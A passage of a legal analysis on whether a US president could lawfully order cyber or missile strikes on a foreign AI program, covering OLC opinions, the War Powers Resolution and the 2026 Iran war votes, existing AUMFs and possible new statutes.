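A president's lawyers would have one good argument left. OLC has repeatedly said that some risk of escalation does not by itself turn an operation into war. The lawyers could argue that the rival would hold back because retaliation might lead to its own destruction, and that a president could reasonably conclude that full-scale war was unlikely. Under Gaiser's approach, they might say only that the president "could" reach that conclusion.

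But the size of the possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. Even a small chance of a nuclear exchange puts millions of lives at risk, far more than a fight with Syria might have cost and far more than the losses in Vietnam that Gaiser used as his benchmark. His reasoning about contingency plans would also weigh against acting without Congress here, because the military very likely has plans for war with every nuclear-armed rival, and officials could not honestly tell OLC otherwise. Engel wrote that the Constitution obliges the president to seek approval before "contemplating military action that would bring the Nation into a war". On OLC's own terms, Case 3 should require a vote in Congress unless there is strong evidence that the rival would not retaliate.

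OLC might not say so to a president who wanted the data center destroyed by morning. Its lawyers wrote the Venezuela opinion in a day and relied on what officials told them about the risks.

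## The War Powers Resolution and the meaning of "hostilities"

OLC's approval covers the decision to start an attack. Once American forces are fighting, they also come under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in November 1973 over President Nixon's veto. It is an ordinary federal statute despite its name, and it requires the president to consult Congress, report within 48 hours, and stop the fighting after about two months unless Congress approves. The most important of these duties depend on whether US forces are in "hostilities", a word that Congress did not define.

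### What each section requires

Section 2(c) lists when a president may send the armed forces into hostilities: after a declaration of war, under a statute that specifically authorizes it, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. A foreign laboratory training a model fits none of these. Presidents, however, treat the list as a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion. Goldsmith's *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, in Executive Functions, recounts that in April 1975 Antonin Scalia, then head of OLC, conceded that section 2(c) "would clearly prevent" President Ford from sending troops to evacuate Americans and some Vietnamese from South Vietnam. He approved the evacuation anyway, because Congress had stated in section 8(d)(1) that it did not intend to change the president's constitutional powers.

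Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. It does not specify whom the president must consult or how long beforehand, and it does not require the president to get Congress's permission.

Section 4(a) requires the president to report in writing within 48 hours when forces enter hostilities or "situations where imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances", when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country, or when a deployment substantially enlarges a combat force already there. Only the first situation starts the 60-day clock, so presidents usually describe a report as "consistent with" the resolution and do not name the situation that prompted it. In 2023 Congress added a requirement to report any unauthorized attack or hostilities involving US forces, offensive or defensive,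 that section 4 does not already cover.

Under section 5(b), the president must stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the fighting or extended the deadline. The count starts when the president submits the report or when it falls due, whichever is earlier. A president who takes the full 48 hours to report therefore has 62 days from the start of the fighting. In the Iran war, for example, the fighting began on February 28, the report reached Congress on March 2, and the limit fell on May 1 (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely, which makes 92 days at most.

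Under section 5(c), Congress can order the forces out sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign.

Under section 8(a), a spending law or other statute authorizes hostilities only if it does so specifically and states that it is doing so. A treaty alone cannot replace authorization by Congress. OLC has resisted the rule on spending laws. In 2000 it concluded that Congress had authorized the 1999 air war over Kosovo to continue past 60 days by funding it. According to Anderson, the executive branch argues that one Congress cannot bind a later one in this way, and that section 8(a) creates at most a presumption.

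### The belief in 60 free days

The War Powers Resolution does not authorize a president to fight anywhere for 60 days. Under section 8(d)(2), nothing in the resolution gives the president authority that the president would not otherwise have, so an attack that needs a vote in Congress on its first day still needs one on its fifty-ninth. ABC News (2026) repeated a common misreading in April when it said that Trump's report on Iran had started a period in which a president "may freely conduct military operations". Goldsmith argues that the legality of the Iran war's first two months depended on Article II of the Constitution, and that the resolution mattered only from May 1, when it might have required even a constitutional war to end.

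In its opinions on Haiti and Libya, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reasoned that Congress would hardly have set a deadline for unauthorized hostilities if it thought presidents could never start them. OLC thus treats the statute as evidence that Congress accepted this presidential power, not as the source of it. The inference is weak because presidents may repel an attack without a vote, and the deadline would make sense even if it covered only that situation.

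Senator Thomas Eagleton, an early sponsor of war powers legislation, turned against the final bill because he feared presidents would treat its deadline as permission to wage war for up to 90 days.

### What counts as hostilities

The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in 1973 that its drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the latter was broader. It included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Two years later, the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, in which US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units, and imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues for the committee's definition because the narrower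 one came from the branch that had tried to block the law with a veto. The committee's definition is probably closer to what Congress meant, but Congress left it out of the statute, which has given the executive branch room to argue for a narrower one.

American drones were still firing missiles in Libya when President Obama's air campaign reached the deadline in May 2011. His administration argued that the operations did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the exposure of American troops, the risk of escalation and the means of attack were all limited. OLC disagreed, but Obama adopted the view that Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended before the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved legislation declaring that the American role was hostilities.

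The second Trump administration simplified the test further. In November 2025 a senior official told the Washington Post that the resolution concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way" and so did not cover drone strikes on suspected drug boats whose crews could not shoot back. On that theory, the resolution would not limit how long a president could bomb a country that could not shoot back. Just Security notes that Trump had reported the first such strike to Congress in September, and that only hostilities could have required the report.

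Another technique is to divide a long conflict into short ones. The Reagan administration fought Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf for at least ten months in 1987 and 1988, but reported each clash separately and sometimes told Congress it considered the matter closed. Each report started a new clock. Obama did the same against the Islamic State in 2014, as did Biden against Iranian-backed militias from October 2023. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing". It would suit a president who expects to attack an AI program more than once, but Anderson points out that earlier administrations generally used it when they could plausibly call the strikes independent and did not clearly expect more.

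Escort missions raise the separate question of whether the president has "introduced" forces into hostilities. The executive branch argues that sailors who are attacked on a lawful mission and shoot back have not been introduced into hostilities. The Reagan administration relied on similar reasoning when it escorted Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. Congress does not have to accept such claims. After hostile fire killed Marines in Lebanon in 1983, it passed a law, which Reagan signed, declaring that the War Powers Resolution's clock had started and authorizing the mission for 18 more months.

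It is much harder to argue that a blockade falls short of hostilities, because a blockade works only if the navy is prepared to fire on ships that ignore it. OLC has called a blockade "a belligerent act", and the Supreme Court treated one as conclusive evidence of war in the Prize Cases. That is partly why President Kennedy called his blockade of Cuba a "quarantine". Whatever the White House called it, a naval cordon to keep AI chips from reaching a rival would, on any ordinary reading, start the Resolution's 60-day clock.

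The War Powers Resolution is hard to apply to cyber operations. In a 2011 report to Congress, the Pentagon suggested that a cyber operation might not introduce armed forces personnel into an area of hostilities, though it could be part of a larger operation that required a report. Operators in Maryland who disable a cooling system on another continent are not exchanging fire with anyone, so the 1975 definition would probably exclude Case 2. Under the 1973 explanation, the attack would count as hostilities if the rival's likely response created a clear danger of armed conflict, even though no shots had been fired. Congress evidently thought that some cyber operations could count as hostilities, since it made the Pentagon's authority to conduct them subject to the War Powers Resolution.

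The CIA is a larger gap, because the statute covers only the "United States Armed Forces". In July 1973 Eagleton proposed an amendment that would have treated employees of any US government agency as members of the armed forces if they fought abroad or advised foreign forces that were fighting. The Senate rejected it, partly because opponents thought the CIA needed a separate law. The covert action rules that followed in 1974 required presidential approval and notice to Congress but set no time limit on operations. A CIA drone strike on a data center in Case 4 would therefore not start the Resolution's 60-day clock. If Air Force crews flew the drone under CIA command, as they reportedly did over Pakistan, the president's lawyers would cite the failed amendment, and their opponents would answer that the crews were still members of the armed forces.

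### Concurrent resolutions after *Chadha*

Congress meant section 5(c) to let a simple majority of each chamber stop a war, but most lawyers think it is unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House alone had overturned a decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that such a measure must pass both chambers and be presented to the president. Under section 5(c), both chambers vote, but they do not present the measure to the president.

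Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* reports, however, that the law professor Michael Glennon argues the Court could distinguish the War Powers Resolution because Congress there exercises a power the Constitution expressly gives it. The immigration statute in *Chadha* gave a decision to the executive and then tried to take it back. The difference is real, but the Court's reasoning was broad, and according to the article the justices are unlikely to narrow it soon.

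Congress responded to *Chadha* in 1983 by creating a fast procedure, available only in the Senate, for joint resolutions, which go to the president and become law if signed. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that opponents of the war therefore used concurrent resolutions in the House and joint resolutions in the Senate, because those were the measures on which they could force a vote. A joint resolution avoids the problem in *Chadha* but needs two-thirds of both chambers to survive a veto. In practice, opponents now need a supermajority to stop a war, even though the Constitution requires a president to win only a majority to start one.

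### The Iran dispute of 2026

In his report of March 2, two days into the war, Trump described his action as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". On April 7 he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The Navy began blockading Iranian ports on April 13, and on April 19 an American destroyer disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then boarded.

On April 30, the day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a congressional hearing that in a ceasefire "the 60-day clock pauses or stops", according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*. Trump went further in his May 1 letter, telling Congress that the hostilities that began on February 28 "have terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since April 7. At an event in Florida the same day, he said, "We're in a war." He also told reporters that day that he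 did not think the law's demand was constitutional, Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* reported, but he left that argument out of the letter.

The letter's argument was weak. The ceasefire did not end the blockade, and the clock runs while involvement in hostilities is imminent, even if nobody is shooting. Goldsmith called the position "so large a legal stretch as to be wrong", though he thought it built on what earlier presidents had done. The administration also had not filed new reports for later incidents, whereas Reagan and Biden did so when they claimed that each clash was separate.

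From May 4 to May 6, the US Navy ran Project Freedom, an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and exchanged fire with Iranian forces. On May 7, US aircraft struck an Iranian port and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war.

Opposition in Congress grew after the deadline passed. On May 19 the Senate voted to bring a joint resolution out of committee, and the next day House Republican leaders postponed a vote because they expected to lose. On June 3 the House passed H. Con. Res. 86, a concurrent resolution under section 5(c), and on June 23 the Senate adopted it without amendment. The resolution directed the president to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack. The House had passed three such resolutions since 1993,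 on Somalia, Iraq and Iran, but the Senate adopted none of them. *Reed Hails Historic Vote to Check Trump's Unauthorized War in Iran*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, noted that no earlier concurrent resolution directing a president to end a conflict had passed both chambers since 1973.

Trump refused to comply. In July he declared the ceasefire over, restored the blockade, resumed bombing and notified Congress that the war had restarted. *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office, reports that he claimed the new attacks were a new conflict with its own 60-day period. But he sent the notice by July 23, so even on his own theory the second period ran out no later than September 21.

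On July 23 the House passed another resolution, and the Senate rejected a similar one (CNBC, *Congress splits on war powers resolutions*, 2026). On September 24 the Senate rejected the House's July measure by one vote (Zengerle, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026). The separate June resolution, which both chambers had adopted, remained in place. The Senate rejected another resolution on November 19, after the midterm elections, and 23 Americans had died in the war by late November (The Delaware Dispatch, *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers*, 2026).

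| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Concurrent resolution | 213–214, failed |
| April 30 | Senate | Joint resolution | 47–50, failed |
| May 19 | Senate | Joint resolution, to bring it out of committee | 50–47, passed |
| June 3 | House | H. Con. Res. 86 | 215–208, passed |
| June 23 | Senate | H. Con. Res. 86 | 50–48, passed |
| July 23 | House | Second resolution | 214–208, passed |
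| July 23 | Senate | Joint resolution | 47–49, failed |
| September 24 | Senate | The House's July resolution | 49–50, failed |
| November 19 | Senate | Another resolution | 48–51, failed |

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Anderson (2026) warned in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still lack the votes to defeat a filibuster or override a veto, so they will have to attach limits to legislation that the president needs.

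Opponents of the Iran war have gained more leverage from funding than from resolutions. Temporary government funding expires on December 11. *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNN report that Republican leaders were negotiating with Democrats and the White House in early December. The deal would limit spending on operations in Iran in return for tens of billions of dollars for the Pentagon. The blockade was still in force, and Trump said on December 1 that the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran.

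Such a deal could backfire on opponents of the war. If Congress gives the Pentagon more money without stating that the money does not authorize the fighting, government lawyers could use the OLC's reasoning on Kosovo to argue that it does. Anderson advises legislators to put an explicit disclaimer in any such bill.

### What a nonbinding resolution can still do

Even if section 5(c) is unconstitutional, H. Con. Res. 86 weakens the president's legal position. OLC's case for presidential power relies heavily on the claim that Congress has long known about and accepted unauthorized uses of force. A vote of both chambers to end a war contradicts that claim. OLC can't easily dismiss the vote as nonbinding, since it has relied on nonbinding statements when they helped the president, as it did over Haiti. Just Security argues that the resolution puts Trump at the "lowest ebb" in Justice Jackson's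 scheme.

After Trump openly restarted the war in July, the Senate rejected three more resolutions to prohibit it. Rejecting a prohibition does not authorize a war, and the War Powers Resolution requires authorization after 60 days, though a government lawyer could cite the votes as evidence that Congress had changed its mind.

### Who could take the dispute to court

Federal courts have never enforced the War Powers Resolution, and a plaintiff has to get past two doctrines to reach the merits.

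The political question doctrine has probably become less of an obstacle to war powers suits. In 2012 the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* that courts must decide whether a president's act violates a statute, and whether the statute is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. Some lower courts had also suggested that they would hear a war powers case once the president and Congress reached a "constitutional impasse", meaning a clear conflict between them and not just a complaint by a few legislators. The June resolution is the best evidence of an impasse that any plaintiff has had, though the Senate's later votes weaken that evidence.

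Standing remains a serious problem. Individual legislators generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. Service members ordered into the fighting have a stronger claim, and courts accepted such plaintiffs during the Vietnam War. But the military can end a soldier's case by reassigning the soldier, and a career officer has good reasons not to sue the commander in chief. Anderson also suggests that a state could claim standing based on costs, such as tuition that its universities must refund to students called up for service.

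Congress could sue as an institution, or either chamber could sue in its own name. H. Con. Res. 86 did not authorize a lawsuit. In July, Republican Representative Thomas Massie joined Democrats trying to sue the White House for ignoring the resolution (DeCamp 2026, *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House*). The Democratic majority that takes over the House in January could authorize a suit without the approval of the Senate or the president.

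NIAC Action's September 24 suit may fail on standing, because an organization that opposes a war will struggle to show a concrete injury of its own. By December, Iranians who had lost relatives were seeking the same ruling, and their injury is far more obvious. No court appeared to have decided the question by then.

### Proposals to change the statute

During the Biden administration, members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills that would largely rewrite the resolution: the National Security Powers Act in the Senate and the National Security Reform and Accountability Act in the House. Both would define hostilities and shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days. The House bill would also make it easier for courts to hear war powers disputes. Neither has become law, and Trump would probably veto anything similar.

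Both bills would also automatically cut off money for any non-defensive hostilities that Congress had not authorized. For an attack on an AI program, this provision would matter more than the shorter deadline because it would apply from the start. An official who spent the money anyway would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids spending beyond what Congress has provided, so the officers and lawyers preparing the strike would have a personal reason to object.

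### The clock in the four cases

Case 1 breaks no equipment and puts no troops at risk, so the president would almost certainly not treat it as hostilities, whoever carried it out. Whether Case 2 counts as hostilities is arguable if Cyber Command carries it out, but the statute does not cover it if the CIA does.

The missile strikes in Cases 3 and 4 are hostilities on any reasonable reading, but they end long before the Resolution's 60-day limit. Just Security cites a review of nearly 40 reports on hostilities that presidents described as protective, such as rescues and responses to threats. In 30 of them, the operation ended within one or two days, often before Congress received the report. For a one-night strike, the president would have to report to Congress within 48 hours, and the Resolution might require nothing more.

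The statute becomes important if the rival hits back. Suppose the rival fires on an American ship two weeks after the strike in Case 4. The president may defend the ship, and under section 2(c) an attack on the armed forces counts as an emergency even though the United States struck first. White House lawyers would probably call the strike a closed incident and the defense of the ship a new one, each with its own 60-day clock. The better reading is that a single clock has run since the strike, because destroying a rival's most valuable data center makes further hostilities likely. If the Navy sends more ships and the Pentagon warns its bases to expect attack, officials can hardly deny a "serious risk from hostile fire", which is the executive branch's own test.

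Repeated strikes are the more likely way around the limit. A president could hit the data center in March, its replacement in July and a third site in November, and report each attack separately. But the strikes would be hard to present as unrelated if the president had publicly promised to keep the rival from rebuilding. Members of Congress could also force votes between strikes. Once both chambers had voted against further strikes, the president could no longer cite congressional silence to justify the next one.

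Votes take time, however. In the Iran war, Congress took 115 days to pass its first resolution through both chambers, and the president ignored it. An administration that believed a rival was days from AGI would have finished its attack by then.

Case 3 shows the statute's limits most clearly. If a nuclear-armed rival answered with conventional strikes on American bases, the fighting might last for months, and the 60-day limit would give Congress a deadline to organize around. If the rival answered with nuclear weapons, the war could be over in hours. Section 5(b), as quoted in The Washington Stand, anticipates something close to this: the duty to withdraw does not apply if an armed attack on the country has left Congress "physically unable to meet". The only part of the resolution that could prevent such an exchange is the duty to consult Congress before the launch, and a president can claim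 that a phone call satisfied it.

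## Authorizations for use of military force already in law

A vote in Congress to authorize force would solve most of the domestic legal problems with Cases 3 and 4. It would put the president at the top of Justice Jackson's scale, supply the approval a war needs to be constitutional, and remove the 60-day limit. A president who doesn't want to ask for a new vote therefore has a reason to look for an existing authorization. Congress usually authorizes force through an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that lets the president use force against a named enemy or for a named purpose.

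### What is in force in December 2026

Two broad authorizations appear to remain. The 2001 AUMF, which Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks, lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the "nations, organizations, or persons" he determines planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those responsible. Its purpose is to prevent them from committing further terrorism against the United States, and it has no expiry date. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) cites a Brown University study that found presidents had acted under this law in at least 22 countries.

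The other authorization still in law is a 1957 resolution that offers Middle Eastern countries protection from communist aggression. No president has ever invoked it, according to *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (2026), from Sen. Mike Lee's office. The House voted 366 to 46 to repeal it in 2021, but the repeal did not become law. Four senators introduced another repeal on July 30, 2026.

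Congress has repealed two of the four authorizations for use of military force that were in law a year ago. On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed a defense act whose section 8370 repealed the 2002 authorization for the Iraq War and the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War. The 1991 law had let the president enforce a list of Security Council resolutions on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) mentions only the 2002 law's repeal. Congress had not repealed a war authorization since the 1970s. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), so removing it took six years even though its enemy no longer existed.

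### How "associated forces" stretched the 2001 law

The 2001 AUMF does not name al-Qaeda. Goldsmith explained in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that legislators described the enemy in general terms because they did not yet know exactly who was responsible for the September 11 attacks. He adds in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026) that many of them believed they were authorizing force only against people with a real connection to the attacks.

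Presidents soon wanted to fight groups that had no connection to the September 11 attacks. Government lawyers borrowed an idea from the law of war, in which a country that joins a war on one side becomes a lawful target for the other. In a March 2009 brief on the Guantánamo detainees, quoted in *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, the lawyers claimed authority over al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the AUMF. Congress adopted the phrase in a 2011 law on detention.

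The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2019 describes how officials decide whether a group is covered by an authorization. They examine its organization, its links with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and its part in their continuing hostilities against the United States or its partners. Covered groups then included al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen, North Africa and Syria.

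The 2001 authorization, passed in response to the September 11 attacks, was harder to apply to the Islamic State because the group was fighting al-Qaeda by 2014. The government reasoned that the group had begun as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which American troops had fought for years, and that a dispute over leadership did not end that war. On December 25, 2025, the United States cited the authorization when it bombed two Islamic State sites in northwestern Nigeria with Nigeria's consent.

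The extensions, however, covered only armed groups, never a state. String (2019), then the State Department's acting legal adviser, said in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that the 2001 AUMF was "not a blank check" and that none of the groups it covered was a state actor. One of those groups, the Taliban, has since retaken Afghanistan and now governs it, but the country has no AI program that would warrant military action.

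### Soleimani and Iran

The executive branch has interpreted the 2002 law more broadly. Congress had authorized the president to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", which in 2002 meant Saddam Hussein. In 2020, 13 years after Saddam's death, the executive branch cited the law to justify the January 2 airstrike in Iraq that killed Qassem Soleimani. He commanded the Qods Force, the arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with militias abroad.

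The Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020) concedes that Saddam Hussein's regime was the main focus of the 2002 Iraq authorization but relies on a long practice of reading the law more widely. In its notice to Congress, the White House maintained that a threat did not have to come from the Iraqi government and could come from militias, terrorists or other armed groups in Iraq. Soleimani was in Iraq and supported militias that attacked Americans there. This reading extended a law about the threat posed by Iraq to threats located in Iraq, which allowed it to cover an Iranian general.

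According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OLC relied on both the statute and the president's own constitutional power to justify the Soleimani strike, and advised that the strike was unlikely to lead to war in the constitutional sense. Iran responded by firing missiles at American troops at an Iraqi air base. The administration first claimed that Soleimani was planning an imminent attack, but Lawfare's *White House Releases Report Justifying Soleimani Strike* points out that the administration's notice to Congress dropped this claim and gave deterring Iran as a purpose.

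The House objected by voting on January 30, 2020, to repeal the 2002 law, and the Senate by voting on February 13 to limit further action against Iran, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *White House Justification for Soleimani Strike*. Trump vetoed the Senate's measure, and the 2002 law remained in force for almost six more years.

In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo only hinted that the 2001 AUMF might apply to Iran, citing alleged ties between Iran and al-Qaeda, according to Just Security's *Unpacking the State Dept. Acknowledgment*. Some al-Qaeda members had passed through Iran before the September 11 attacks and others lived there afterward, so the argument that Iran had "harbored" them was not absurd. But the 9/11 Commission had found no evidence that Iran knew of the plot.

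Two members of the House asked for the administration's position. The State Department replied on June 28, 2019, that it had not "to date" read either law as authorizing force against Iran, except to defend American or partner forces on missions under those laws. Roll Call's *State Department aides won't rule out existing authorizations allowing for attack* (2019) reports that Senator Bob Menendez noticed the words "to date", which left the administration free to change its mind.

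The Trump administration never used the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) against Iran. Anderson says the argument that the law covers Iran is widely seen as unpersuasive, and notes that the administration did not rely on it even for the strike that killed Qassem Soleimani. Trump based both the June 2025 strikes and the 2026 war on his constitutional powers. Goldsmith thinks the 2001 AUMF matters less today partly because presidents have built strong substitutes for it from those powers.

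### Could an old authorization reach an AI program?

A lawyer determined to fit Case 3, the missile strike on a nuclear rival, under the 2001 AUMF would first argue that Congress included "nations" because it expected that the president might attack a state, and that "he determines" lets the president identify the enemy. The lawyer would then need to link the rival to terrorism, perhaps because its intelligence service once sheltered an al-Qaeda leader or because the Islamic State uses its models to plan attacks. Finally, the lawyer would argue that Congress passed the law to prevent terrorism, and that a rival with AGI could give terrorists something far more dangerous.

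The 2001 authorization does not cover a foreign AI laboratory merely because terrorists use its software. Congress authorized preventive force only against those responsible for September 11 or those who sheltered them. Even the government's broad test for associated forces requires a group to fight alongside al-Qaeda or the Taliban, which such a laboratory has not done. A test loose enough to cover the laboratory would surely have covered Iran, whose ties to al-Qaeda are much better documented than those of any likely AI rival.

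The rule about defending troops gives a president slightly more authority. If militias in Syria used a model running in the rival's data center to steer drones at American soldiers fighting the Islamic State, the soldiers' mission under the AUMF would include a right to protect them. That might justify disabling the servers guiding the drones, but it would not justify destroying a data center because it was training a better model.

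Case 4, with the data center in a weaker third state, is no easier under the 2001 law, which depends on who the enemy is, not where the data center is. The 1957 resolution does depend on location. It covers the Middle East, and Gulf states are plausible hosts for large data centers. A clever lawyer might also argue that China, which is ruled by a Communist Party, is controlled by what the resolution calls "international communism". But the resolution authorizes force only to help a Middle Eastern nation that requests help against armed aggression. In Case 4 the host has not asked for help or been invaded, and the United States would be the one attacking it.

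These strained readings would also help little where a president most needs authorization from Congress. OLC would probably approve Case 4 on the president's own authority, so a doubtful statute adds little. Case 3 should require Congress to actually decide to risk war with a nuclear power, and Congress made no such decision about an AI laboratory in 2001 or 1957.

### Taiwan, allies and economic emergencies

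Three other kinds of law could be mistaken for authorizations of force. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is the most likely to be, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China is the most likely target. The Act says that an attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be "of grave concern to the United States". It also provides for arms sales to Taiwan and makes it US policy to maintain the capacity to resist coercion. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and the two must decide on a response "in accordance with constitutional processes". That phrase does not change who may order an attack.

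The North Atlantic Treaty and the mutual defense treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines commit each party to act under its constitutional processes. They apply after an armed attack on an ally, and an AI training run is not an armed attack. Under the War Powers Resolution, a treaty alone cannot authorize hostilities.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has the loosest trigger. The president can use it after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and a rival's progress toward AGI would very likely qualify. But its powers cover property and transactions, not military force. The president could freeze a laboratory's assets in American banks and forbid Americans to sell it equipment or services, but could not use the act to bomb its data center.

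### Three resolutions that gave authority in advance

During the Cold War, Congress passed three resolutions for presidents who wanted permission to use military force before they knew whether they would need it. The resolutions covered Formosa (now usually called Taiwan), the Middle East and Vietnam.

| Resolution | What Congress allowed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Formosa, January 1955 | Force to protect Formosa, the nearby Pescadores islands and "related positions" against armed attack | Congress repealed it in October 1974 |
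| Middle East, March 1957 | Force to help a Middle Eastern nation that asks for help against armed aggression by a communist-controlled country | Still in force |
| Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964 | "All necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces and prevent further aggression, and force to help certain Southeast Asian states that asked | Congress repealed it in January 1971 |

President Eisenhower asked for the Formosa Resolution while Chinese forces were attacking islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. He wanted Beijing to see that Congress stood behind him, and the resolution's vague phrase "related positions" let him avoid saying which small islands he would fight for. He never had to use the authority. This is the closest precedent to MAIM, because a public threat backed by a legislature is more believable than one made by a president alone.

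President Johnson asked Congress for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution after the Navy reported two attacks on American destroyers off North Vietnam. The second attack, on August 4, 1964, almost certainly never happened. Congress passed the resolution within days, with two senators and no House members opposed, and Johnson later used it to support a war that involved more than half a million American troops. Senator Wayne Morse, one of the two opponents, had argued that such resolutions amounted to declarations of war made in advance.

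All three resolutions were to lapse when the president determined that peace and security in the area were reasonably assured. No president made that determination, which would have meant giving up power. Congress kept the right to end the 1957 and 1964 resolutions by concurrent resolution, a method that probably became useless after *Chadha*. Even after signing the repeal of the Tonkin resolution, President Nixon went on fighting for two more years, relying on his power as commander in chief.

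### What a statute on foreign AI programs would have to settle

The best recent model is the *2026 Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iran*, a bill that Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2026. It would have let the president "demolish, degrade, or defeat" Iran's nuclear weapons program, so it was aimed at a technology as well as a country. It excluded sustained ground combat and would have expired on July 30, 2026, with up to 30 more days to wind down. It had not become law by that date.

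An AI version would first have to identify a target. Barrett could name Iran, but naming China in a statute would be close to announcing an enemy, so Congress might prefer to describe the danger and let the executive branch apply the description. *After the AUMF* (2013) recounts that Chesney, Goldsmith, Waxman and Benjamin Wittes proposed this approach for new terrorist groups. It works badly for AI because a law aimed at any foreign program close to AGI would cover a British or French company as easily as a Chinese laboratory, unless Congress exempted allies. Congress would also have to decide whether the authority covered a rival's hardware in a third state, as in Case 4.

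The Cold War resolutions were meant for armed attack and aggression, so they offer little help in choosing a trigger for an AI statute. Waiting for either would be too late to stop a rival from reaching AGI, so Congress would have to authorize force based on a program's capabilities rather than its owner's past actions. Like a presidential order with a trigger, the statute would need a condition that officials can measure, such as the size of a training run. But a fixed threshold would become outdated as methods improve, and a rival that knew the threshold could avoid it by splitting a run among several sites or training a smaller model more cleverly.

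Tonkin shows why it matters who certifies that the condition is met, and when. Under the 1991 Gulf War authorization, the president had to tell congressional leaders that diplomacy had failed before using force. In 2002 Congress let the president make a similar determination up to 48 hours afterward. The 1991 rule is better for an AI program, because a mistaken strike on a nuclear power cannot be undone. Congress could also require the director of national intelligence to sign the determination and record any dissent among the agencies. It could not make the strike depend on a committee's approval without conflicting with *Chadha*.

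Any authorization with an expiry date would have to expire quickly, perhaps after a year, because ordinary systems may soon meet a threshold that only the most advanced system meets today. The Iraq laws stayed in force because opponents had to win a vote to end them, whereas a fixed expiry date would require supporters to win a vote to continue the authority. The executive branch will resist such a date, as String told the Senate in 2019 that any new AUMF must have no sunset and no geographic limit.

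Barrett's bill required a report every 30 days, covering casualties, legal justifications and any operations the president conducted under other authority. Congress already receives a yearly report, under section 1549 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, listing the groups the president may use force against. Neither schedule suits an attack that lasts one night. An AI statute would need notice before the strike, at least to congressional leaders, and regular reports on the intelligence in months without military action.

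Barrett's requirement to report on other authorities points to the hardest drafting problem, which is that a limit in an authorization restricts only the power that the authorization gives. Senator Lisa Murkowski described her own planned Iran authorization as both a permission and a limit, according to KTOO's *Murkowski asserts Congress's role in war, diverging from her Alaska colleague* (2026). But if the training run fell just below the threshold, or the law had expired the week before, the president could still order the strike as commander in chief and ask OLC to approve it. To prevent that, Congress would have to state that the statute was the only authority for attacking foreign AI programs, and find enough votes to override the likely veto.

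## Self-defense and sabotage under international law

Congress can decide who may order an attack on a foreign AI program, but it cannot make the attack lawful under international law. The executive branch's view that the UN Charter does not bind the president in domestic law does not change this. International law ranks hostile acts by gravity, and the graver the act, the more the injured state may do in response.

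### From intrusion to armed attack

An armed attack entitles the injured state to use force. Lesser wrongs entitle it only to countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which the state takes to make the wrongdoer stop.

| Wrong | What the attacking state does | What the injured state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Interferes on another state's territory without consent. States disagree about whether this is a separate wrong in cyberspace. | Countermeasures, if it is a wrong |
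| Prohibited intervention | Coerces another state over matters that state may decide for itself | Countermeasures |
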